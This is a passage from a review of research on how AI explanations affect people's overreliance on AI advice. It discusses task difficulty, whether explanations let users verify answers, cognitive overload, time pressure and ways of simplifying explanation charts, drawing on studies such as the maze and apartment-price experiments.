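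The results for accuracy were weaker. When the AI was wrong, people with highlights chose the right profession more often overall (p = 0.045). The gap again seemed to narrow on harder decisions, but not significantly (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answers more often than people who worked without the AI. When the researchers divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference between the groups in how much the AI's mistakes had influenced them.

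The interaction is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Difficulty varied across only 14 biographies, with difficulty scores from 0.10 to 0.66, many between 0.4 and 0.5. The statistical model accounted for differences between people but not for differences between biographies other than difficulty, so a few unusual biographies could have produced much of the pattern. The researchers had instead expected highlights to make no difference to easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

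A smaller experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), Zhang and different colleagues had 34 people identify objects in noisy images, first alone and then with an AI's answer. In one session, the answer came with a heatmap. The researchers used EEG to sort the decisions into low and high mental workload. When workload was low, people relied on the AI appropriately and did better with it than they or the AI did alone, but they overrelied on it when workload was high. The heatmaps had no significant effect in either case, though participants had only six seconds for each answer, which left little time to study them.

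The mazes and the biographies also differed in what the explanations contained. A highlighted path contains every step needed to reach the exit, and it always exposed the AI's mistakes. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but they aren't enough to establish the person's occupation. Researchers would have to vary the kind of difficulty and the kind of explanation separately to find out which accounts for the opposite results.

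### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by assuming that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer earns 40 cents per maze on average, while someone who catches and corrects every mistake earns 50. A perfect check is therefore worth

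0.20 × 50 cents = 10 cents

Effort can also be expressed in cents, as the amount someone would pay to avoid it. Suppose checking a hard maze costs 15 cents of effort without an explanation, 14 cents with written directions and 4 cents with a highlighted path. If a check is worth 10 cents, it is worth the effort only with the highlighted path. The written directions save some effort, but not enough to make anyone start checking.

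In an easy maze, checking the AI's answer might take two cents' worth of effort unaided and one cent's worth with a highlighted path. Both are well below ten cents, so people check either way and the path does not change overreliance.

For an ambiguous biography, cost is not the only problem. If a check catches just 30% of the AI's mistakes, it is worth

0.30 × 0.20 × 50 cents = 3 cents

Even if highlighted words reduce the cost of checking to four cents, the check is not worth making. More generally, a check is worthwhile if

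share of errors it catches × share of advice that is wrong × value of a right answer > verification cost

An explanation can therefore lead people to check answers they would otherwise accept if it reduces the effort of checking enough to make checking worthwhile, or if it helps them catch enough additional errors to justify the effort.

| Task | Value of a check | Cost without an explanation | Cost with an explanation | What people do |
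|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 10 cents | 2 cents | 1 cent | Check either way |
| Hard maze, written directions | 10 cents | 15 cents | 14 cents | Accept either way |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 10 cents | 15 cents | 4 cents | Check only with the explanation |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | 3 cents | 5 cents | 4 cents | Accept either way |

Under this model, the design of a test can also create or hide an effect. If a right answer earned a dollar instead of 50 cents, a perfect check would be worth 20 cents, and people would check hard mazes even without help. The highlighted path would save effort but no longer reduce overreliance. If the reward stayed at 50 cents but the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, a check would be worth 2.5 cents, and people who knew this would ignore even the highlighted path. An explanation that reduces overreliance in a test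 with many AI errors may therefore not reduce it in a product that rarely makes mistakes.

A more realistic calculation would include two further costs. Discovering that the suggested exit is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, so the user still has to solve the maze. At 15 cents of effort in 20% of cases, this adds three cents on average, which brings the total for a highlighted path to seven cents. Checking can also lead people to reject right advice. If they did so for 5% of the right answers, they would lose

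0.05 × 0.80 × 50 cents = 2 cents

which leaves the check only just worth making.

People caught more mistakes when right answers paid a larger bonus, which supports the account. But money can't be the whole benefit, because people still used the highlighted paths in the first maze study, which paid no bonus. They may have wanted to do the job well, or enjoyed the mazes, as some said they did. People also probably don't calculate any of this consciously, and they can only guess how often the AI is wrong.

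The model explains the results for the easy biographies less well. If these took little effort to check without help, highlights should have made no difference. Perhaps participants, who earned only a penny for each right answer, were reluctant to read whole biographies, and the highlights made it easier to notice that the AI had relied on an odd word. Zhang and colleagues have no measurements that could confirm this.

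### Explanations that let users verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations can help people and AI do better together than either does alone only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer. A faithful description of the AI's reasoning may not help users do this, and an explanation unrelated to that reasoning can still be useful if it lets them confirm that the answer is right.

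Their model for a good explanation comes from computer science. It can take a very long time to find out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, finding a path through a maze may take a long search, but following it is quick.

Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let users easily verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that confirms this, which settles the question. In the other, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so users can't judge the answer without reading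 the rest.

In the film review example, the AI gives a believable reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead users to reject it. Even if they don't, they have to solve the problem from the beginning. Highlights can still expose an obvious fault, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such clear warnings are rare.

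They support the argument with a table of 29 experiments. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and people with the AI outperformed both. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the explanations did not allow verification, but people with the AI still outperformed both. They also did so when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

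Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the two groups of experiments also differ in other ways. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involved predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The kind of task may explain the difference in results as well as the kind of explanation does.

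Being able to verify an answer in principle is also not enough. Written directions through a maze allow the same check as a highlighted path, but they did not reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree and saying that an explanation needs to make it easier. They suggest, for example, that highlighting 90% of a path might be enough.

Another of Fok and Weld's examples is less convincing. Suppose a maze has three exits and the user must find the one with the shortest route. They expect that showing the route to a single exit would not help much, but showing the shortest route to each exit would. Users could then compare the lengths of the routes they were shown, but they would still have to trust that the AI had not missed a shorter one.

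Guo and colleagues object to the theory itself, arguing that verifiability and usefulness coincide only if the explanation directly reveals the truth. They argue that an explanation may also help by showing that the AI is unreliable in certain cases, prompting users to rely on other knowledge. They reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting words raised accuracy by ten percentage points compared with the AI's answer alone (95% interval 7 to 13). Showing similar reviews as examples raised it by eight points (4 to 11), and even highlighting random words raised it by seven (3 to 10).

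Even random highlights raised accuracy, so explanations can improve accuracy without helping people verify the AI's answers. But the AI was far more accurate than people on this task, so just persuading them to accept its answers would have raised their scores. This result is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim. They are concerned with whether people using AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as useful.

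Verifiability also doesn't fully explain the results for the biographies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highlights helped on easy decisions because people who know the answer can verify the AI's answer. But these people can do that without highlights, so the theory doesn't explain what the highlights added.

Testing whether an explanation allows verification would be better than deciding by inspection. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether people judge it correctly without seeing a justification. They then show people the justifications and average their accuracy across the four groups. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however good the AI is, because the answers are correct in only two of the four groups.

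Nineteen students also judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% of the time with one. With only about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The students were already good at the task, so the justifications could do little to help them.

Some answers cannot be verified when the user has to decide. Two loan applicants may look identical, but one may repay while the other defaults. If the AI recommends both loans, the usual definition of overreliance counts approving the one that defaults as a mistake, although the lender could not have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy, by asking whether the AI was more likely than the user to be right given what the user knew. Researchers who want to measure how well explanations expose mistakes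 should choose cases where the available information can show that the AI is wrong.

### Piloting and reporting difficulty

A pilot study can show whether a task is suitable before researchers pay for the full experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend starting with people who receive no explanations, because their decisions show how much room for improvement there is. In Bansal and colleagues' review-sentiment tasks, the explanations added little useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Researchers could have predicted from a pilot that the explanations would not help much.

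Researchers should also have people do the task without the AI and record their accuracy, time and agreement on each case. Taken together, these can distinguish different kinds of difficulty:

- If people take a long time but nearly all reach the right answer, the case is complex.
- If they disagree even after taking their time, it probably has high decision difficulty.
- If they quickly agree on a wrong answer, the case is misleading, and a score based only on agreement would call it easy.

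More pages or larger images don't necessarily make a task harder. Before they turned to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. When they asked participants how they had used the AI, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in another said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the long passages. Asking pilot participants how they worked can reveal such shortcuts. The researchers chose mazes after another task had failed to show the effect they expected, so the benefit of highlighted paths may not extend to many other tasks.

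A pilot with only a few people gives only a rough idea of difficulty. Vasconcelos and colleagues had six people attempt each maze without help. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one failed. But there is about a 38% chance (0.85⁶) that all six will solve a maze that 85% of people can solve, and about a 26% chance that at least one will fail a maze that 95% can solve. Testing each maze with 30 people would sort them much more reliably.

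In a further pilot, researchers can measure verification directly by showing people the AI's answers, with or without explanations, and asking only whether each answer is right. The time people take gives an estimate of how much effort checking takes, and the share of the AI's mistakes they find shows how much checking can achieve. If people take almost as long with the explanations as without them, and find no more mistakes, the explanations are unlikely to reduce overreliance among people who can choose not to check.

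Measuring how difficulty changes the effect of an explanation takes far more data than measuring the average effect. If half of the participants do easy cases and half do hard ones, the difference between the effects in the two groups has twice the standard error of the average effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many people. Each level of difficulty also needs its own large set of cases with wrong advice.

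Few papers report enough for readers to compare the difficulty of their tasks. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers on decisions made with AI and found that researchers had rarely considered task complexity. One team had chosen its task because many datasets were available, and another because earlier studies had used it. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of appropriate reliance also neglected task difficulty.

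Salimzadeh and colleagues describe complexity with a scheme developed in the 1980s by Robert Wood, who studied how people perform tasks. The scheme covers how many distinct pieces of information a task requires, how many steps it involves, and whether either changes while people work. These properties are the same for everyone, but how hard people find a task also depends on their skill. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the complexity of the case and people's accuracy without help both influenced how they relied on the AI, so papers should report task complexity and unaided accuracy.

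| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Pieces of information, number of steps and any changes during the task | Allows comparison of complexity with other tasks |
| Accuracy and time without the AI, for each case | Shows how hard the intended users find the task |
| Share of people choosing the commonest answer, with the numbers of options and raters | Shows decision difficulty |
| Time taken and errors found when people are asked to check the AI's answer | Shows whether the explanation makes verification easier |
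| Overreliance at each level of difficulty, with and without explanations | Prevents opposite effects from cancelling out |

Results at each level of difficulty can also be used to estimate an explanation's effect in everyday use. Overreliance can occur only when the AI is wrong, which is often on hard cases, so the estimate should weight each level by its share of the AI's mistakes rather than its share of all cases. Suppose an explanation lowers overreliance by ten percentage points on easy cases and not at all on hard ones, and that 80% of everyday cases are easy. If the AI is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, then out of every 100 cases it makes four mistakes on easy ones and six on hard ones. Easy cases account for 40% of its mistakes, so the expected reduction is four points, whereas weighting by share of all cases would give eight.

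## Testing whether an explanation overloads its users

An explanation can be hard to use even when the task is easy. An explanation overloads people if it takes up so much of their working memory that they do worse than they would with an easier version of it, or with no explanation. But explanations also fail for other reasons, and a poor score alone doesn't show why an explanation failed.

| Reason for failure | Evidence that would point to it |
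|---|---|
| The explanation contains nothing useful | Users do no better with plenty of time and a simple layout, and even an ideal user would gain little |
| Users trust the AI too much | They notice that something is odd but still accept the answer |
| Users are not interested | They don't open the explanation or can't answer questions about it, and they do better for higher pay |
| The explanation overloads users | They do better when it takes less effort to use, and worse when something else competes for their attention |

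The most direct test for overload is to change the load while keeping the information and the advice the same. Researchers can change the form of the explanation, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did when they compared highlighted maze paths with written ones. They can also leave the explanation alone and make the situation more demanding, with a time limit or a second task. A test with a time limit needs people who see advice alone as well, because hurrying makes people less accurate even without an explanation. Here are some invented results:

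| | Advice alone | Explained advice | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 74% | 80% | +6 points |
| Time limit | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

The time limit lowered people's scores by four points without explanations and by 14 points with them. If hurried people had skipped the explanation, its effect would have dropped to about zero. A clearly negative effect suggests that people tried to use the explanation and it hindered them, or that they glanced at it and found it convincing.

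### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, report four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight. Participants saw either the weight it gave to each fact (an open model) or only its prediction (a hidden one). The open two-feature model was short enough to learn:

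predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented, not from its predictions.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments from New York's Upper West Side and then judged 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth of the participants had no model. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it ignored this imbalance. The researchers had invented the final one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million.

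People with the open two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On the ten ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. On the last apartment, people with open models stayed closer to the inflated price than people with hidden ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the test statistics.

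Two results for the other unusual apartment, which sold for $649,000, are hard to reconcile. People with open models estimated its price less accurately (p < 0.001), but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction of $1.1 or $1.2 million (p = 0.24). An estimate between the true price and the prediction gets closer to one as it gets further from the other, so the two results should have been similar.

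The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were similar, though the gap on the last apartment grew to about a third of a standard deviation.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they had heard of the model. They then saw its prediction for each apartment and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

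weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway from their first estimate to the prediction. The average weight did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.205). This time, people with open models also corrected the inflated price about as much as people with hidden ones. The experiment was large enough to detect a gap like the one in the second experiment.

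In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, either open or hidden. About half of each group saw a red message next to two overpriced apartments. The message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One of these apartments was the last one from the earlier experiments, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Participants didn't have to guess the model's predictions or give an estimate beforehand. People with the open model again corrected the prices less than people with the hidden model when there was no message, but there was no significant difference between the groups when the message was shown.

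| Experiment | Guessing the model's predictions (open two-feature model against the rest) | Following it on ordinary apartments (open two-feature against hidden eight-feature) | Correcting the price of the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms (open against hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.5) | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2. Lower prices | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
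| 3. Own estimates first | Not measured | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4. Without the message | Not measured | Not reported | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4. With the message | Not measured | Not reported | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the open models overwhelmed people, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People would have been more likely to notice the combination if they had read a message about it or studied the apartment before seeing the model. In the first two experiments, people who saw the open eight-feature model, which showed the most numbers, also did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

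### Other explanations for the apartment results

The researchers thought of overload after the third experiment, then went back to the first two to compare the open eight-feature model with the others. Before the first experiment, they had predicted only that the groups would differ in how well they corrected mistakes, not which would do worse. The fourth experiment was a planned test, but again they did not predict a direction. They recorded price estimates and confidence, but not mental effort.

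The open two-feature model, at least, was informative. People learned to predict its output, and its formula reveals the flaw, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there are. Lack of interest is harder to rule out, because everyone received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy. Random assignment should have spread uninterested people evenly across the groups, but a screen full of numbers may have discouraged some participants from trying.

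Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or given. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People with the open two-feature model guessed its predictions accurately, so for the overpriced apartment they saw a high number. People with hidden models expected the model to account for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead. Anchoring could therefore explain all three results, but it can't be the only cause, because the open model still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody made a guess.

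The open model may also have persuaded people. Its formula attributes $1,050,000 of the last apartment's price to the three bathrooms, which could make $1.5 million seem reasonable. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had worked with the open two-feature model made first estimates for new apartments that were closer to its predictions than other people's were, apparently because they had begun to value apartments according to its formula. In the first experiment, people with the open two-feature model were slightly more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature one (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but the difference was not significant in the second. A message telling people to consider the odd layout would counteract persuasion as well as overload.

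Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people caught mistakes, although eight weights should have done more harm than two if overload were the cause. They therefore used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment. Its formula contains three numbers, which seem too few to exhaust anyone's working memory. The numbers might still have distracted people without overloading them, by drawing attention to the bathrooms and away from the bedrooms.

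The message's effect is also less certain than the table suggests. A significant difference without the message and a non-significant one with it don't prove that the message changed anything, and the paper reports no direct test. If the estimates with and without the message were about equally precise, the published statistics imply that the message reduced the harm from the open model for one apartment (p ≈ 0.01) but not clearly for the other (p ≈ 0.19). The third experiment can't isolate the effect of answering first, because it also had a shorter practice phase without the model and showed people every apartment twice.

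All of these comparisons are between a model whose workings users can see and one whose workings are hidden, so they vary the amount of information as well as the mental effort. A cleaner test would show everyone the same weights and vary only how easy the layout makes them to use. People should correct more mistakes with the easier layout if the problem is overload, but not if it is persuasion.

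### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the form of explanations while keeping the logic the same. Participants read sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so nobody could draw on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien who is calm when it is sunny wants spices or grains. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check a given recommendation against them, or to decide whether changing one observation would make a difference.

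The rules had two, five or ten lines, and their conclusions had two or five terms. In other versions, the researchers varied how often each condition appeared, or added new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that the rules used more than once. They either named each concept and defined it on a separate line, or wrote out its conditions wherever the rules used it.

| Change to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer, medicine | Extra time, food |
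|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did. After correction for multiple tests, the effects of extra lines and terms were significant in only one of the two settings. These results suggest that designers should worry more about new concepts than about repetition, which they often try to reduce by keeping rules from overlapping.

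Lage and colleagues came closest to a pure test of load when they compared named concepts with written-out ones. People took longer with named concepts, although the researchers had expected names to help by shortening each rule. Perhaps this was because people had to find the definition in one line and apply it in another, which is a form of split attention.

None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have taken more time over harder explanations to stay accurate. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower, and people tended to answer just before time ran out. An explanation that slows people by a few seconds in a relaxed test might therefore cause errors in a busy workplace, but the main experiments did not test this.

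The analysis includes only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Those who remained could already handle such rules, so the effects might be larger among ordinary users. The experiments also can't show whether the explanations were worth the effort, because every question was about the rules themselves and nobody could have answered without them.

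### When more explanation helps

In Anderson, Dodge and colleagues' *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people learned most from the fullest explanation. In the study, 124 people without AI training studied a program that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. At each turn, the program's tank attacked one of four areas. Some participants saw heatmaps of what had influenced the program, some saw bars showing the points it expected from each option, some saw both, and some saw neither. After 14 turns, the participants described how the program worked, and the researchers marked their answers.

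People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw none (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone improved scores significantly. The bars revealed a flaw in the program, which predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies. All eight participants who noticed this flaw had seen the bars. The evidence that the heatmaps helped is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the program changed its behaviour when it was about to die had seen heatmaps, but so had about half of all participants.

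These participants had 12 minutes for the first turn and eight for each later one, so they had time to absorb two explanations. Their task was also to understand the program, whereas the people pricing apartments had to notice something odd about a particular case. Understanding the program did not lead people to predict its next move reliably. Their accuracy varied greatly from turn to turn, and no group improved over time.

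*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team later came to believe participants were using up "cognitive energy" on working out how to study a program, as well as on understanding it. The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army developed in the 1970s. Users say what they think the program should do, watch what it does, and then use the explanation to work out why.

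In a study with experienced gamers, everyone had the same explanations, as a test of load requires, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems with the program, against 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001). They found a significantly larger share of the program's ten known flaws, and significantly more of their reports were correct. But the procedure also made people predict and explain the program's moves, so it may have worked by getting them to think harder instead of sparing them effort. The team did not isolate the effect of predicting first.

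If both too little and too much explanation can be a problem, an amount in between may work best. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) had 280 people rate explanations of an AI's credit decisions. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three factors and was either a plain reason ("because X"), a counterfactual ("if X had been different") or a more complicated "even if" sentence. People found explanations with two factors the most understandable, giving them over 80% positive ratings. Explanations with three factors scored slightly lower, and those with one factor scored below 75%. Counterfactuals did slightly better than the other two types.

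Liedeker and colleagues call this a "sweet spot", but the ratings for detail don't peak at the same point. About 35% of people thought an explanation with one factor was detailed enough, compared with 50% for two factors and 60% for three. An explanation with three factors also contains more information than one with two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load. The study also did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

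Ratings of understandability can be misleading about whether an explanation overloads its users. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. The group shown counterfactual explanations rated them harder to understand than the group shown feature-based explanations rated theirs (p = 0.015), but the two groups were about equally accurate.

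### Time pressure and second tasks

Radiologists and nurses often have to use explanations in a hurry or while doing something else. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) turned the alien puzzles into a medical game in which people prescribed as many correct treatments as they could. In the larger of its two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes, some of them with a countdown for each patient. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving their own answer, some got a mixture, and some had no AI.

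People who saw the AI's help immediately were quicker than the other groups and accepted more wrong advice, but only under time pressure. In the smaller experiment, 159 people played four five-minute rounds, with a timer in every other round. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timer was removed. Researchers studying time pressure should therefore compare separate groups of people with and without it.

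*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) is a smaller study of how people assess pathology images with an AI. The average reliance score of its 28 participants rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure (one-sided p = 0.005), while their confidence hardly changed. Neither this study nor Swaroop's can show whether explanations add to the strain. Swaroop's participants always got the recommendation and the explanation together, and the pathology study compared only advice with and without time pressure.

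Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both time pressure and explanations. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. About a third saw the AI's answer alone, a third also saw highlighted words, and a third saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT. Everyone judged 24 reviews, giving a first answer before seeing the advice. The AI was right on half of them. For eight of the reviews, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

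Without a time limit, the written explanations improved both relative AI reliance (how often users corrected a wrong first answer after right advice) and relative self-reliance (how often they kept a right first answer despite wrong advice). The time limit significantly lowered both measures (p < 0.01 for each) and cancelled the benefit. It also lowered both measures when the explanations were highlighted words. When users saw advice without an explanation, the time limit hardly affected relative AI reliance but reduced relative self-reliance.

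This looks like overload, but hurried people may have stopped reading the explanations, which would also have removed the benefit. They spent about 20 seconds on each timed review and 30 on the others, so they rushed more than they needed to. Both measures fell, which means people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith think that people relied more on the AI, and one participant said so, but following the AI more often would have raised relative AI reliance.

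Haduong and Smith report no direct test of whether the time limit did more harm with explanations than without them, which is the most important comparison for assessing overload. They also did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons, and they found no clear effect of pressure on relative AI reliance in their overall statistical model.

Even less evidence comes from studies that give people a second task. Researchers could test for overload by having people remember a string of digits while they judge each case, then checking whether this hurts performance more among those who get explanations. White and colleagues' vibration test did not compare advice that came with an explanation to advice alone.

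A second task can also fail to detect any difference in load. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) used one while people solved probability problems presented in different formats, and found no differences between the formats, even after allowing for people's working memory capacity. The researchers point out that a second task has to be hard enough to add to the load without overwhelming people, which is difficult to achieve with a varied group recruited online. They suggest adjusting the difficulty for each person, for example by finding the level at which that person gets 75% of the task right.

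### Expertise and enjoyment of thinking

An explanation may overload one person and not another. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember as nine items but easy for anyone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Likewise, an estate agent might see immediately that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, and have plenty of attention left for the model's formula.

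Few of the experiments can test whether prior knowledge reduces the load of an explanation. The apartment and hotel studies recruited online workers, and the alien puzzles were designed to make prior knowledge useless. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Wang and Yin (2022) on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, a subject participants knew something about. Feature-based explanations did well on several measures, including understanding and appropriate trust, but this doesn't show that knowledge reduced the load, because experts and novices also differ in confidence, motivation and much else. A better test would randomly assign some novices to practise with the explanations, then check whether time pressure harms them less than it harms the other novices.

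People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. One might expect people who score high on it to cope better with demanding explanations, but the findings that Cau and Spano review are inconsistent:

- In a 2021 experiment on nutrition, Buçinca and colleagues tried designs that made people think before accepting advice. People with high need for cognition generally performed better, and those with low need for cognition found the task more mentally demanding.
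- In a 2019 study of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues, explanations made people with low need for cognition more confident and people with high need for cognition less so. A follow-up a year later found no effect of the trait on how people perceived explanations.
- In hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that the trait changed how explanations affected overreliance.

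Cau and Spano tested the trait in a loan study. They gave participants a six-item questionnaire and split them at the median into a low and a high group. Everyone practised on eight loan applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it and rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 7. The AI was right on five of those eight. Depending on the condition, participants had no AI help, the AI's answer with its confidence and general accuracy, or that information plus one of four kinds of explanation.

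The high and low groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or cognitive load (p = 0.47). The published standard errors imply that the high group's odds of a right answer were between 0.85 and 1.25 times the low group's, and that its average difficulty rating was between 0.32 points lower and 0.16 points higher. Large average differences are therefore unlikely, at least for loan decisions of this kind.

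Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex. Another possibility is that it matters mainly when a design forces people to think, as in the nutrition experiment, because otherwise even people who enjoy thinking can skip the explanation. Cau and Spano's analysis compared the two groups overall. To find out whether demanding explanations suit some people better than others, researchers would have to test whether the effect of adding an explanation to advice depends on the trait, and whether that effect changes when the same explanation becomes harder to use.

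## Changing how explanations are presented and testing the result

When an explanation doesn't help users, designers can make it easier to use or get users to put more effort into it. The wrong choice can do harm. Forcing people to study a chart that already confuses them adds to their mental effort, while simplifying a chart that nobody reads may only remove useful detail.

### Counting what people have to read

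A designer who wants an easier explanation needs a way to estimate how much mental effort it takes before testing it on people. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) estimates this by counting the pieces of a chart that a reader has to take in.

They start from a generalized additive model, which predicts a house price, for example, by adding up one amount for each feature of the house. A curve shows how each amount depends on its feature, so a model with 12 features has 12 charts to read. A linear model replaces each curve with a single weight, drawn as a "lollipop" (a dot on a stick). It is quick to read but usually less accurate. COGAM mixes the two in three steps:

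1. Count the chunks. People tend to see each stretch between two turning points as a unit, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again counts as three.
2. Calibrate the count against reading time, because a lollipop may take more or less effort than a piece of a curve.
3. Build many versions of the model. The software drops the least informative features, turns the features that are closest to a straight line into lollipops, and smooths the remaining curves. The designer then picks a version with an acceptable load and accuracy.

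The estimated load is

load = curved chunks + α × straight-line charts + β × lollipops

To find α and β, the researchers had 305 people study sets of charts with four, eight or 12 features. The participants knew they would have to remember the charts. Reading time rose by about 4% for each curved chunk, 7% for each straight-line chart and 5% for each lollipop (assuming natural logarithms). If a curved chunk counts as 1, α is about 1.8 and β about 1.2. The published β is 0.686, which seems to be relative to a straight-line chart instead of a curved chunk.

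With these weights, 12 lollipops have a load of 14.4. Three curves of three chunks each plus four lollipops have a load of 13.8, so a few curves can replace a larger number of lollipops without adding load. Twelve such curves would have a load of 36.

The calibration doesn't show that bends in a curve take effort, though. In the fitted equation, reading time rose with the number of curved charts, but for a fixed number of charts, each extra chunk was associated with about 7% less time. The data could hardly separate the two effects because the number of chunks rose almost in step with the number of charts. Removing whole charts is therefore a safer way to reduce load than smoothing their curves.

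How much accuracy a simpler version loses depends on the data. Abdul and colleagues tested four datasets. In two of them, some simpler versions were as accurate as the full curves and had a load as low as the linear model's. In the third, reducing the load always reduced accuracy. In the fourth, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the full curves.

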